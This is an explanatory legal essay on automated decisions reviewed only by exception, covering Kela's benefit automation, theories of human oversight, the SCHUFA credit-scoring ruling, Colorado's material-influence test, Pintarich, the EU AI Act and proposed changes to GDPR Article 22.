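# When AI systems decide first and people review only the exceptions: legal responsibility and human oversight

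## How a machine's first decision comes to bind

In review by exception, an automated system decides a large number of individual cases first. Most of its decisions take effect without anyone looking at them, and people examine only the cases that the system refers to them or that somebody contests. Review by exception is used in public benefits, tax, credit, hiring, health cover and arbitration.

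A machine determination is an outcome that an AI or other automated system produces for a particular case. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to decide cases, and the supplier is the organisation that builds or sells it (statutes usually write "developer" or "provider"). The software need not be AI in the current sense. Kela, Finland's national benefits agency, awards child benefit, maternity grants and much student aid without human input, using only rules that follow from the legislation, with no machine learning or statistical modelling. The Finnish public broadcaster Yle reported in February in *Clear News* (2026, kept in Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive) that Kela had automated about 20 percent of its decision-making and that a new system costing almost 600 million euros would raise the share to about 80 percent. Kela is building the system with the consultancy PwC and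 plans the first wider deployment for the second half of 2027.

When a decision of this kind turns out wrong, there may be no official who made it. This raises the questions of who is responsible for a case that no person saw, and what "human oversight", which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, can mean in such a case.

### One claim from intake to correction

In spring 2026 Kela moved unemployed people from two older benefits to a new general social security benefit. One such person's claim passes through every stage of the arrangement.

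Under the procedure Kela adopted for the change-over, the claimant's regular unemployment report, a form they already know, triggers the decision when it arrives. The system checks that the payment period ends on 30 April 2026 or later and that nothing prevents the claimant from receiving the new benefit from 1 May. If both conditions are met, the system itself makes the determination, ending the old benefit and granting the new one in the same step.

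A report that meets the same conditions goes straight to an automatic decision; otherwise, an official has to deal with it. In a referral, the system's own rule sends a case to a person before the outcome takes effect. Kela's rule is a yes-or-no condition, but a system built on a statistical model can refer cases by probability. It estimates the chance that its own outcome is wrong and passes the case to a person when the estimate exceeds a set figure, the referral threshold. A case that no person examines at this stage or any later one is a machine-final case.

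Under section 31a of Germany's code of benefits procedure, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case (*SGB X*, edition of the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, the federal employment agency). The authority must also consider relevant facts that the claimant has supplied and that the automatic procedure would miss. It therefore cannot ignore a note explaining an unusual circumstance just because the form has no field for it.

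Next, the decision takes effect. The Finnish claimant finds it in writing in OmaKela, Kela's online service, and can ask for a copy by post. Kela includes a statement that the decision was automatic and explains where to get more information and how to appeal. Under the German code, a decision takes effect for the claimant on notification. An electronic decision counts as notified on the fourth day after the authority sends it, unless it arrives later or not at all. It may be sent without a signature or an official's name.

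A claimant who thinks the start date or the amount is wrong can then challenge the decision. Notice matters again at this stage. In a British benefits case, *AS v Secretary of State for the Department of Work and Pensions (UC)*, published by the National Archives, the claimant could not appeal against a revised decision because the department had never notified it. The value of a challenge depends on whether it leads to meaningful human review, which is review by someone with the evidence, time, competence and authority to reach a different outcome. An override occurs when that person replaces the machine determination with a different one.

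A German authority can also correct a decision without an appeal, and the rules favour the claimant. If the authority withheld a benefit because it misapplied the law or relied on wrong facts, it must withdraw the decision retroactively, even after the deadline for appeal has passed. Back payment covers up to four years. An error in the claimant's favour is harder to undo. Someone who has already spent the money in good faith can usually keep it, and for a continuing benefit the authority normally has only two years to act. The duty to repair an underpayment is strong on paper, but it arises only once the mistake comes to light in the individual case, and in a machine-final case nobody is checking for mistakes.

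### Preliminary and binding at once

A decision can be both preliminary, meaning still open to change, and binding, meaning it has effect until someone changes it. Administrative law combined the two long before agencies had AI. Under the Social Security Administration's *Effect of an initial determination* (1986), an initial decision on an American's benefits is binding unless the claimant asks for reconsideration in time or the agency revises it. In Britain, the section of the *Social Security Act 1998* headed "Finality of decisions" makes decisions final subject to the Act's other provisions, which include revision and appeal.

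A binding preliminary determination is the automated version: a machine determination that takes effect at once and stands unless a person later changes it. For decades a clerk filled this slot. Britain opened it to machines in the 1998 Act, under which a benefit decision may come from an officer or from a computer "for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The wording ties the officer to the running of the computer, and no officer needs to have read the file. (Whether a score or a recommendation already counts as "the decision" is a separate legal question.)

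An outcome that is binding but open to change stays in place until someone challenges it, usually before a deadline and while the outcome is in effect. If it had no effect until an official confirmed it, the agency would have to act first. The agency could also challenge a binding outcome, but this is mostly left to the claimant because nobody at the agency has seen the case. The claimant has to notice the error and understand which rule it breaks, possibly while living on a reduced income. A claimant whom the system has overpaid has little reason to object, so such errors can remain until the agency looks for them.

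To see who bears the burden of acting, it is more useful to ask what happens if nobody does anything than to look at the document's label. Kela also issues automatic *proposed* decisions on student aid, for instance to recover aid from a student who earned more than the annual limit. The proposal becomes final if the student does not request a review, so a student who disagrees has to act here too.

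### Gate, corrector, and the person who hears a challenge

Asking the same question of the official instead of the claimant distinguishes the roles a person can have. These roles are usually described in loose spatial terms, such as a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace this spatial description with a causal test.

Baum and Laux define a person as in the loop of a decision process if and only if no run of that process can effectively produce a decision without the person's contribution, and the person is in the loop because of that dependence. They compare this person to a gate. A person is on the loop if two conditions hold. First, every default run (one in which nobody outside the process intervenes) effectively produces a decision without them. Second, in at least one possible run they intervene and so prevent, modify or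 override the decision or the process itself. Baum and Laux compare this person to a switch, though "corrector" is a plainer name.

The word "effectively" is important here. Suppose Kela's system worked out the new benefit, but the decision could go out only after an official clicked "approve". That click is a sign-off, an approval without which the machine determination has no effect. The official might approve every claim within seconds and never change one, but no claimant would get a decision without the click. Baum and Laux therefore class a mandatory sign-off as a gate even when it is pure routine, because how carefully someone approves has no bearing on whether the approval is necessary. If the official instead has an hour to stop the decision before it goes out by itself, the official becomes a corrector. Baum and Laux argue that this is a different kind of role, whereas an older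 scale of automation levels places the two set-ups at adjacent levels, as if the machine had merely gained a little more authority.

The presence of a gate is therefore not evidence that anyone checks anything. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study that uses the taxonomy, states that a gate people pass routinely provides no oversight. Empirical evidence, rather than a definition, is needed to establish how often reviewers fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking.

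*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) borrows from computability theory and classifies human involvement by counting the points at which a person's answer can change what the machine produces. If the person can only let the process finish or stop it, the arrangement is trivial monitoring. If the machine hands over once and the person's answer is the output, it is an endpoint action. Repeated exchanges that shape the result are involved interaction. A bare approve-or-stop sign-off would count as trivial monitoring here, although Baum and Laux class it as a gate. The two schemes disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things that both matter to a claimant waiting on a decision. This one measures how much a person can contribute, and Baum and Laux's measures whether the process needs the person.

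Correctors differ in when they can act, and Baum and Laux distinguish three timings:

- **Before effect** (synchronous). An official watches decisions as they form and can stop one. Elapsed time is irrelevant: if Kela held each day's decisions overnight so that someone could pull out a doubtful one, that would still be correction before effect.
- **After effect** (asynchronous). Someone reviews logs or past cases periodically, and what they change is the system's later behaviour. A sample audit, the full human re-examination of randomly chosen cases that would otherwise be machine-final, belongs here.
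- **By rules set in advance** (anticipatory). Someone fixes the limits within which the system may decide and can revise them in the light of how it performs. Baum and Laux treat a choice that nobody can revisit as ordinary design.

Finnish practice leaves an unusually clear record of rules set in advance. When Kela (2026) began automatically rejecting bills that social assistance applicants submit for uncancelled health-care appointments, the head of its development unit formally adopted the procedure, supported by a data-protection assessment and a quality-control plan. Nobody can appeal against the adoption decision itself. Similarly, according to the pension insurer Varma's *Adoption decision* (2026), a management team approved its procedure for ending self-employed people's pension insurance on 10 February, and it started two days later. In both procedures, the closest to human decision-makers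 are the managers who approved the rules before any of the cases arrived.

An appeal officer fits awkwardly into this scheme. The officer can override a decision, as correctors do, but acts after the decision has taken effect. Baum and Laux hold that correction at that stage can change the process but not the individual decision, yet an appeal can change the individual decision. It is easier to treat the appeal as a new process with its own gate, since no ruling can issue without the officer. Unlike every corrector on the agency's own staff, the officer can act only once a claimant has started an appeal.

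Kela's change-over could put people in all three places within a week. One claimant's report meets every condition, and the new benefit arrives with no official involved, though the manager who approved the rule and any colleague who later audits a sample might still matter. Another claimant's report shows an obstacle, so an official has to decide and acts as a gate. A third claimant appeals an automatic decision that seems to have the wrong start date, and a person hears the appeal. Baum and Laux point out that whether there is "a human in the loop" depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. There is one for the referred claims but not for the procedure as a whole, so a deployer who describes the whole procedure by its referred cases gives a false picture of the rest.

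One employee may also hold several roles, deciding referred claims in the morning and auditing automatic ones in the afternoon. Baum and Laux consider this coherent, but they warn of conflicts of interest and lost distance, and recommend a second, structurally independent layer of review. Distance can also be lost gradually. Their example is a clinician who has worked with an automatic warning system in intensive care for so long, while overseeing it, that they have adopted its way of ranking danger. The clinician can still intervene, but with less independent judgement. A benefits official who has learned from the system what a suspicious claim looks like would be in the same position.

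Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor operations consciously and intervene where necessary, and who is in a position to do so, so as to reduce the risks from the AI substantially. They concede that it remains hard to specify how much reduction is enough. Under this definition, a case in which the machine's decision became final can be under human oversight even though nobody opened it. The definition is coherent, but it offers little to the claimant with the wrong start date. An audit that finds the fault may protect future claimants, but this claimant still has to appeal unless the agency also reopens old decisions.

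## Finding which step the law treats as the decision

Refusing a loan usually takes several steps, even if it looks like one event to the applicant. Suppose a credit agency's software calculates a score from the applicant's payment history, and the agency sells the score to a bank. The bank's software compares the score with a cut-off. A loan officer may open the file, and a computer prints the refusal letter. Any of these steps could be "the decision" in law.

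Identifying which step is the decision has to come before the other legal questions, because duties and liability attach to the decision and to whoever makes it. If the bank makes the decision, the agency that produced the score may have no duty to explain it. If no step counts as a decision, the applicant may have nothing to challenge. The answer for the same loan differs under European data protection law, a new Colorado statute and an Australian court ruling. The EU's AI Act adds a fourth test, which covers the system before anyone has applied for a loan.

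### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. On a narrow reading, this places little restriction on a credit agency, because the agency only calculates a score and a lender refuses the loan.

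In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether calculating a credit score could itself be an automated decision. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only informed its business customers, who made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

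The Court of Justice set out three conditions, all of which must hold:

- **There is a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word. The Court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness as a probability.
- **It rests solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's scoring was profiling by software, and nobody disputed this.
- **It has legal or similarly significant effects.** This condition turned on what lenders did with the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a score that is too low leads to refusal in almost all cases.

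The judgment's working test comes from the third condition. If a lender "draws strongly" on the score, so that the score plays a determining role in granting credit, producing the score is the decision. The Court set no percentage for what counts as "strongly". It took the finding about refusals from the Wiesbaden court and did not itself examine lending practice.

Much of the Court's reasoning concerns a gap in protection. Under the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can obtain meaningful information about the logic involved. If the score were only a preparatory step, OQ could not claim that information from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have taken an automated decision. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally does not have the information, since it bought only the score. The Court concluded that treating the score as preparatory would let companies circumvent Article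 22 by dividing the work between them.

In the loan example, the agency has made the decision if the bank refuses nearly everyone with a comparable score. In that case, the agency needs one of the exceptions to Article 22 for its scoring and has to answer the applicant's questions about the scoring logic. Article 22 may apply to the bank too, because the Court left open whether the bank's refusal could also be an automated decision, and its reasoning does not limit a loan to one such decision.

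*To Score Is to Decide* (Nathan Genicot, Verfassungsblog, 2023) welcomes the result but notes the awkward consequence that whether a score is a decision now depends on how the buyer uses it. If one bank applies an automatic cut-off and another treats the score as one factor among several, the same score for the same person is a decision in the first case and possibly not in the second. Yet the agency must fulfil some of its duties to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know whether the buyer will be a bank, landlord, employer or insurer. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency's score as a decision, and points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which agencies disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how the scores are later used.

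### When the machine decides who reaches a person

SCHUFA concerned a chain of two organisations. The same difficulty arises inside one organisation when only some cases go to people, as in review by exception. Two years before the judgment, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale examined it in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), a legal analysis of what they call multi-stage profiling.

Suppose the bank's software refuses every applicant below the cut-off and sends the others to a loan officer, who considers each one carefully. The bank can truthfully say that people are involved in its lending, and its statistics might show an officer working on most applications, but the applicants with low scores never reach the officer. Binns and Veale call attention to this selective automation, in which a process with adequate human input overall is fully automatic for some of the people in it. Baum and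 Laux's point about the boundary of a process, which came up with Kela's referred claims, has legal consequences here, because whether a court finds human involvement depends on whether it looks at the whole procedure or only at the refused applicant's path through it.

Binns and Veale identify four further complications:

- It may be unclear at which stage the decision occurs.
- A step could be significant because of what it might do to anyone in the process, or only because of what it did to this person.
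- An automated early stage can close off outcomes so that a person acting later cannot restore them. A recruiter who reads ten shortlisted applications with great care still cannot hire the eleventh candidate.
- Attention to the final step can draw scrutiny away from earlier ones that matter more.

They doubted that courts and regulators would draw clear and consistent rules from such cases. SCHUFA has since established where the decision occurs in one common structure, in which an outside score nearly determines the outcome. The ruling leaves open whether to assess the procedure as a whole or each individual's path through it. Assessing the individual's path seems the better reading, because Article 22 protects a person from a decision about that person, and they are not protected by a human reviewing someone else's application.

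The reverse arrangement is harder to classify. A bank could let its software approve all applicants with high scores and send those with low scores to an officer, so that only a person ever refuses. But if the officer refuses almost all of them, the bank is drawing strongly on the score, and by the reasoning in SCHUFA the score itself counts as the decision.

In April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers' appeals against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The issue was how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being "solely" automated. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud, and it maintained that employees had reviewed the cases. The court held that Uber had not shown this human involvement to be much more than symbolic. In the Ola case, it also treated the fraud-probability scores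 and earnings profiles that Ola used in allocating rides as automated decision-making. In 2021, an Amsterdam district court had been more willing to accept the companies' accounts of human involvement.

A routine sign-off makes the employee a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but in these rulings the Amsterdam court looked at what the employee contributed, and an employee can give a required approval without contributing anything. A bank whose officer initials each refusal would therefore be in a weak position under Article 22, and would itself have to describe what the officer did. The rulings differ from SCHUFA in who is responsible. Uber and Ola used their own systems on their own drivers, so discounting the human step left responsibility with the deployer, whereas SCHUFA extended it to the company that supplied the score.

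### Colorado's test of material influence

The Colorado General Assembly instead left the decision with the deployer. Its *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) imposes duties when automated decision-making technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning one about access to, eligibility for or the terms of things such as lending, jobs, insurance and public benefits. A score can therefore trigger these duties without being the decision itself.

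To meet the definition, the system's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning more than a trivial one. It must also affect the outcome, for example by constraining, ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial or clerical uses do not count.

It is difficult to prove from outside that a score influenced somebody's thinking. The attorney general's rules deal with this by presuming it. Matt Staney, who writes a newsletter on recruiting, quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026). An output is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it is a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision-making process. The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

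- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output,
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so,
- had the authority to conduct a review of their own, and
- had expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the deployer decided against the AI's output also helps rebut the presumption. The rules include the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. Staney concludes that the employer can't rebut it if the manager hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else. Staney also quotes advice from the law firm Fisher Phillips: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

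If the officer who refused the loan saw the score, the law presumes that it mattered. The bank can answer with a record showing that the officer had the applicant's income statements, had enough time to read them, and could have approved the loan. If nobody opened the file and the software applied the cut-off, the presumption is hardly needed, because the score was plainly a factor and affected the outcome. Either way, the bank has the duties of a deployer, which include telling the applicant within thirty days what role the system played and, on request, offering human review so far as that is commercially reasonable. A notice already required by federal credit law can serve for the disclosures if it contains what Colorado requires.

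The credit agency's position is less clear. The statute places separate duties on developers, who must document their systems for deployers, but an agency that runs the software itself and sells only the scores does not clearly fit that role. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, acknowledged that the Act does not explicitly contemplate a deployer relying on a system that an outside vendor operates. SCHUFA's arrangement, in which one company scores applicants and another refuses them, is of this kind. The department asked whether its rules should define such vendors and require them to help.

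#### An argument about the threshold

The August notice also offered two meanings for "de minimis factor". Under the first, only a trifling, trivial or incidental factor would qualify, and a score would not become trivial merely because other factors weighed more. Under the second, a score could be de minimis whenever it was not a substantial factor. If a loan officer gave the score a little weight and the applicant's income a great deal, the law would cover the decision under the first meaning but might not under the second.

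Business groups wanted a higher threshold. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) objected that a non-de minimis factor was a far lower bar than California's regulations set. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce asked the department to narrow the presumption to the statutory standard.

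California's rules, by contrast, apply only where technology substantially replaces human decision-making, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* means that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A bank whose loan officer meets these requirements is outside the Californian rules.

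But much the same evidence would help that bank in Colorado. Both lists include an independent look at other information, the authority to decide and knowledge of the subject, and Colorado's also includes time for the review. For a bank with a serious review, the main practical difference may be that Colorado presumes the score counted, so the bank needs a record of its review.

Evidence of a thorough review does not prove that the score was trivial. An officer can study a file for an hour, find the case close and let the score settle it. The review was independent, but the score still changed the outcome. Business groups complain that the presumption reaches too far, but if the bank's evidence of review is enough to rebut it in such a case, the rebuttal also excludes some decisions that the statutory definition appears to cover.

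#### Where the Colorado law stands

The Act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Staney reports that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026 but that they were not yet final in early December. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and it gives applicants no new right to sue. A company usually first gets sixty days to cure a violation, if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible.

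Enforcement cannot begin yet either. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's earlier AI law, and the federal government joined the case on its side. The parties agreed to a stay, which a magistrate judge granted in April (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, *Minute Order*, 2026). The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, including SB 26-189. It bars the attorney general from starting an investigation or any other enforcement over violations that occur up to fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days of the rules' final adoption.

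The order protects violations based on when they occur, so the attorney general could not pursue a refusal from the protected period even after the ruling. A Colorado applicant refused a loan in early January may well have legal rights that nobody can enforce for them.

### A letter with no decision behind it

Australian public law has produced the opposite result, in a case where the person affected wanted a computer-generated letter to count as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer owed tax and a large amount of interest. After discussing payment with the tax office, he received a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, described as including the estimated interest. He paid it. The tax office later claimed further interest and said that the letter had been a mistake. An officer had entered information into a computer template but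 had not checked the resulting letter before it went out.

The taxpayer argued that the letter recorded a decision to release him from the remaining interest. By two to one, the Full Federal Court held that there had been no such decision, so he still owed the interest. The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, required both that someone reach a conclusion through a mental process and that there be an outward sign of that conclusion. The letter was an outward sign, but no officer had considered the interest and concluded that the tax office should waive it.

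Justice Kerr dissented. Kerr thought the legal idea of a decision cannot stay fixed while technology changes how agencies decide, and that some decisions now involve no human mental process. Kerr was also concerned about certainty, because people arrange their affairs around official letters. If an agency can disown an inconvenient letter by showing that nobody thought about the outcome, recipients cannot know in advance which letters they can rely on.

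The majority's reasoning is persuasive on the facts. A clerk's mistake with a template does not look much like an agency exercising a power, and the tax office had not set up a system to decide on interest. The test causes difficulty when it is applied to a system that is meant to decide. *Pintarich* concerns official powers, so it does not govern a private bank's refusal. But if the lender were a public agency, and its software applied the cut-off and sent the letter, no mental process would have addressed the application, and the majority's test, taken literally, would mean that the agency had not yet decided. The applicant might ask a court to order a decision but would have no refusal to overturn. An applicant whose loan the software approved could not be sure of the approval either.

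Legislatures can avoid this result by providing that a computer's output counts as an official's decision. Australia's social security legislation does so for programs that the responsible official has arranged to use, and the British Act of 1998 has a similar effect for benefit decisions. *Pintarich* matters most where an agency has automated a power without such a provision.

### Human involvement under the AI Act

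The AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, without identifying a decision in an individual case. Its strictest duties apply to systems it calls high-risk. An annex lists the high-risk uses, which include evaluating people's creditworthiness, except in systems for detecting financial fraud.

Human involvement enters through an exemption in Article 6(3). A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decision-making. The wording resembles Colorado's, although here influence is a matter of what the system is for. The exemption has four routes:

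- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A supplier of credit scores cannot use the last route, even if it argues, as SCHUFA did, that it only prepares other people's decisions. Under the same provision, a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, and scoring someone's likelihood of repaying is profiling. The classification is therefore the same whether the bank's officer reads every file or none.

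Article 6(5) requires the European Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The text of the Act already gives the answer for the refused loan, but examples can help a supplier whose tool sorts documents or checks a finished assessment for inconsistencies. The guidelines cannot remove the rule on profiling, and they do not bind the Court of Justice, in draft or final form.

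The consequences also differ from those of Article 22. The supplier must build and document the system to the required standard, and the bank must use it as instructed and assign people to oversee it. Both duties exist before anyone applies for a loan, and an applicant cannot learn from either of them which step was the decision.

### Whom the tests make responsible

The table applies the tests to the same refusal, with the agency supplying the score and the bank sending the letter.

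| Test | What matters | Result for the refused loan | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR after SCHUFA | Whether the bank draws strongly on the score | The score is a decision if low scores almost always lead to refusal | The agency, and possibly the bank |
| Colorado's material influence | Whether the score was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome | Presumed if the bank reviewed the score, unless it can show a real review | The bank; the agency's role is unclear |
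| *Pintarich* majority | Whether someone reached a conclusion by a mental process | No decision if software alone refused (public lenders only) | The agency running the scheme still has to decide |
| AI Act | What the system is intended for | High-risk, with or without a loan officer | The supplier and the bank |

An arrangement can fall under several of these tests at once. A bank in the EU may have to satisfy both the GDPR and the AI Act for a single score, and satisfying one does not exempt it from the other.

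The objection to the broad tests is that they treat every score as a decision. If any score that someone looks at, however briefly, triggers legal duties, organisations will either send applicants too many notices or stop using scores that improve their judgement. CCIA raised a similar concern in Colorado, warning that the statute's ambiguities would disrupt routine commercial and employment operations.

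The objection is weaker for SCHUFA than it looks, because the ruling depends on a finding about what lenders did. A bank that often lends to people with low scores, after considering other evidence, is not obviously drawing strongly on the score. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score and another refuses 55. The first comes close to the Wiesbaden court's "almost all cases", but the second would be hard to fit within that phrase. The agency still does not know which kind of bank it is dealing with. Verfassungsblog's proposal to count every credit agency score as a decision would solve that problem, but the objection would then apply in full to credit scoring.

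Colorado's threshold is lower, so more scores will meet it, but the statute limits its scope in other ways. It excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, translate, route or present information for human review, as well as advertising, routine customer-service triage and fraud prevention. The rights to an explanation and to human review arise only after an adverse outcome. The fraud-prevention exclusion might cover Uber's and Ola's fraud systems, which the Amsterdam court treated as a source of automated decisions. The Act's employment provisions also apply only to work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship.

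Narrow tests have a more serious weakness for review by exception, because the organisation controls whether they are met. If duties apply only when no person is involved, a deployer can avoid them by adding one. If a decision requires a mental process, an agency can leave a court with no decision to review by removing the last official from the procedure. Broad tests cover some scores that did little harm, but a deployer cannot escape them merely by rearranging the steps. They also fit what the people in these cases wanted. OQ and the Australian taxpayer both argued that a decision had occurred, because she wanted to learn how SCHUFA had scored her and he wanted to hold the tax office to its letter.

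## Checking that the law lets a machine decide alone

Once a deployer knows which step the law treats as the decision, it has to check whether a machine may take that step alone. A public agency such as a tax office has only the powers that legislation gives it, so it needs a legal rule that lets the machine decide. A private firm, such as a bank deciding on loans, may decide however it likes unless the law restricts it, so it needs to check for restrictions.

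### A power stays with whoever received it

An official or body that is given a power by statute must exercise it itself unless the statute allows delegation, expressly or by implication. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a statutory scheme had given local boards in Britain the power to discipline dockworkers. The London board left the task to its port manager, who suspended several men. The Court of Appeal held that the suspensions had no legal effect, whether or not the manager had judged the men fairly, because the board had no authority to delegate the power.

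A large government department could not function under a strict version of this rule, because no minister can read every file. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English courts therefore let civil servants exercise a minister's powers. The official's decision legally counts as the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it. Software does not fit easily into this arrangement, because it holds no office and nobody can discipline it. An agency could argue that the software is only a tool, and that the officials who wrote its rules made every decision in advance. That argument is plausible for a program that checks a date and adds two sums, but much less so for a statistical model whose outcome in a given case the agency cannot predict.

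A legislature can settle the doubt by saying that a computer may decide, as Britain did for benefits in the 1998 Act. Finland's tax administration automated decisions without such a clear provision. In 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman found that the practice had no adequate basis in law, partly because it was unclear which official answered for the decisions. But even when the law lets a computer decide, the rule the computer applies may still be unlawful. Australia's social security law already let computers decide when the Robodebt scheme raised debts by a method that the law did not support.

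A private lender has no public power to delegate, so it can refuse customers by algorithm as long as it obeys the laws on matters such as discrimination, consumer credit and data protection. Colorado's new Act likewise attaches duties to automated decisions without requiring anyone to get permission for them. In the EU, the difference between agencies and firms is smaller, because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts both. An agency there has to satisfy both public law and data protection law, even if it complies with the AI Act.

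### Three exceptions in the GDPR

In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice treated the right in Article 22(1) as a prohibition, so a deployer can break it even if nobody objects. Article 22(2) has three exceptions:

- **Contract.** The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the deployer.
- **Law.** EU or national law authorises the decision and itself contains suitable measures to protect the person.
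- **Explicit consent.** The person has expressly agreed to it.

A public agency will normally need the second exception. Consent has to be free, and someone who needs a benefit to pay rent is hardly free to refuse. Employers who ask job applicants to consent face the same problem. A bank is more likely to rely on the contract exception.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) requires the deployer to provide safeguards, including at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must itself provide the safeguards, so an agency cannot make up for missing ones by publishing a good complaints policy. Article 22(4) allows automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial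 public interest. Both cases also require suitable safeguards.

Most of the argument about the contract exception concerns the word "necessary". Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, automation is not necessary if other effective and less intrusive means exist. It may be necessary, for example, when an employer receives tens of thousands of job applications and cannot practically make a shortlist without automated sifting. On this reading, a bank with enough loan officers to read every application has a weaker case for automation than that employer.

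### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the provision as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) prints the proposed wording. It would still allow a significant decision to be "based solely on automated processing" only on the grounds of contract, law or consent. But the contract ground would apply even if a person could have taken the decision.

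*Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper by AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, says the proposal departs from a general ban. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects in *Beyond Simplification* that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services.

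The new opening words would probably matter less than the change to the contract ground. "Only where" would still forbid automated decisions outside the three grounds, although courts would lose one reason to read those grounds narrowly. The contract change would alter the result for the bank with enough loan officers, because having staff available would no longer count against automation. The bank would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract.

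In the Council of the EU, member states have resisted part of this. In March, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that the first Council compromise had dropped the weakening of Article 22. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, again refers to a right not to be subject to such decisions. Its recital 38 nevertheless says that a deployer may automate a decision even if a human could also take it, and should choose the least intrusive method when several automated methods are equally effective.

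Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but lack the force of its articles. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, therefore regards the May draft as a retreat from the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22. Barczentewicz writes for a research centre that lobbied for much of the Commission's data reform. The paper also criticises the draft for leaving the criteria for these decisions to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. This criticism is weaker, because the current GDPR already gives the EDPB much the same task.

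On 21 October 2026 the member states' ambassadors agreed a negotiating position on the whole package. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that talks can start only once the European Parliament has its own position, and that more than 1,000 amendments have been proposed there. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February and reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Until a new law takes effect, the existing Article 22 applies. A bank that relies on the proposed contract clause to automate its refusals today is breaking the law if it does not meet the existing necessity test.

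Regulators are still enforcing the existing text. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22. The EDPB has also chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its coordinated enforcement in 2027, according to *Automated Recruitment*, an early December article by the compliance firm Privacy Track.

### Britain permits most automated decisions

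Britain has gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. A deployer no longer needs one of three exceptions and can rely on almost any ordinary legal ground for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. The Act excludes one new ground, "recognised legitimate interests", which covers purposes such as preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people.

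Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A machine may take a significant decision based on such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if using the data serves a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

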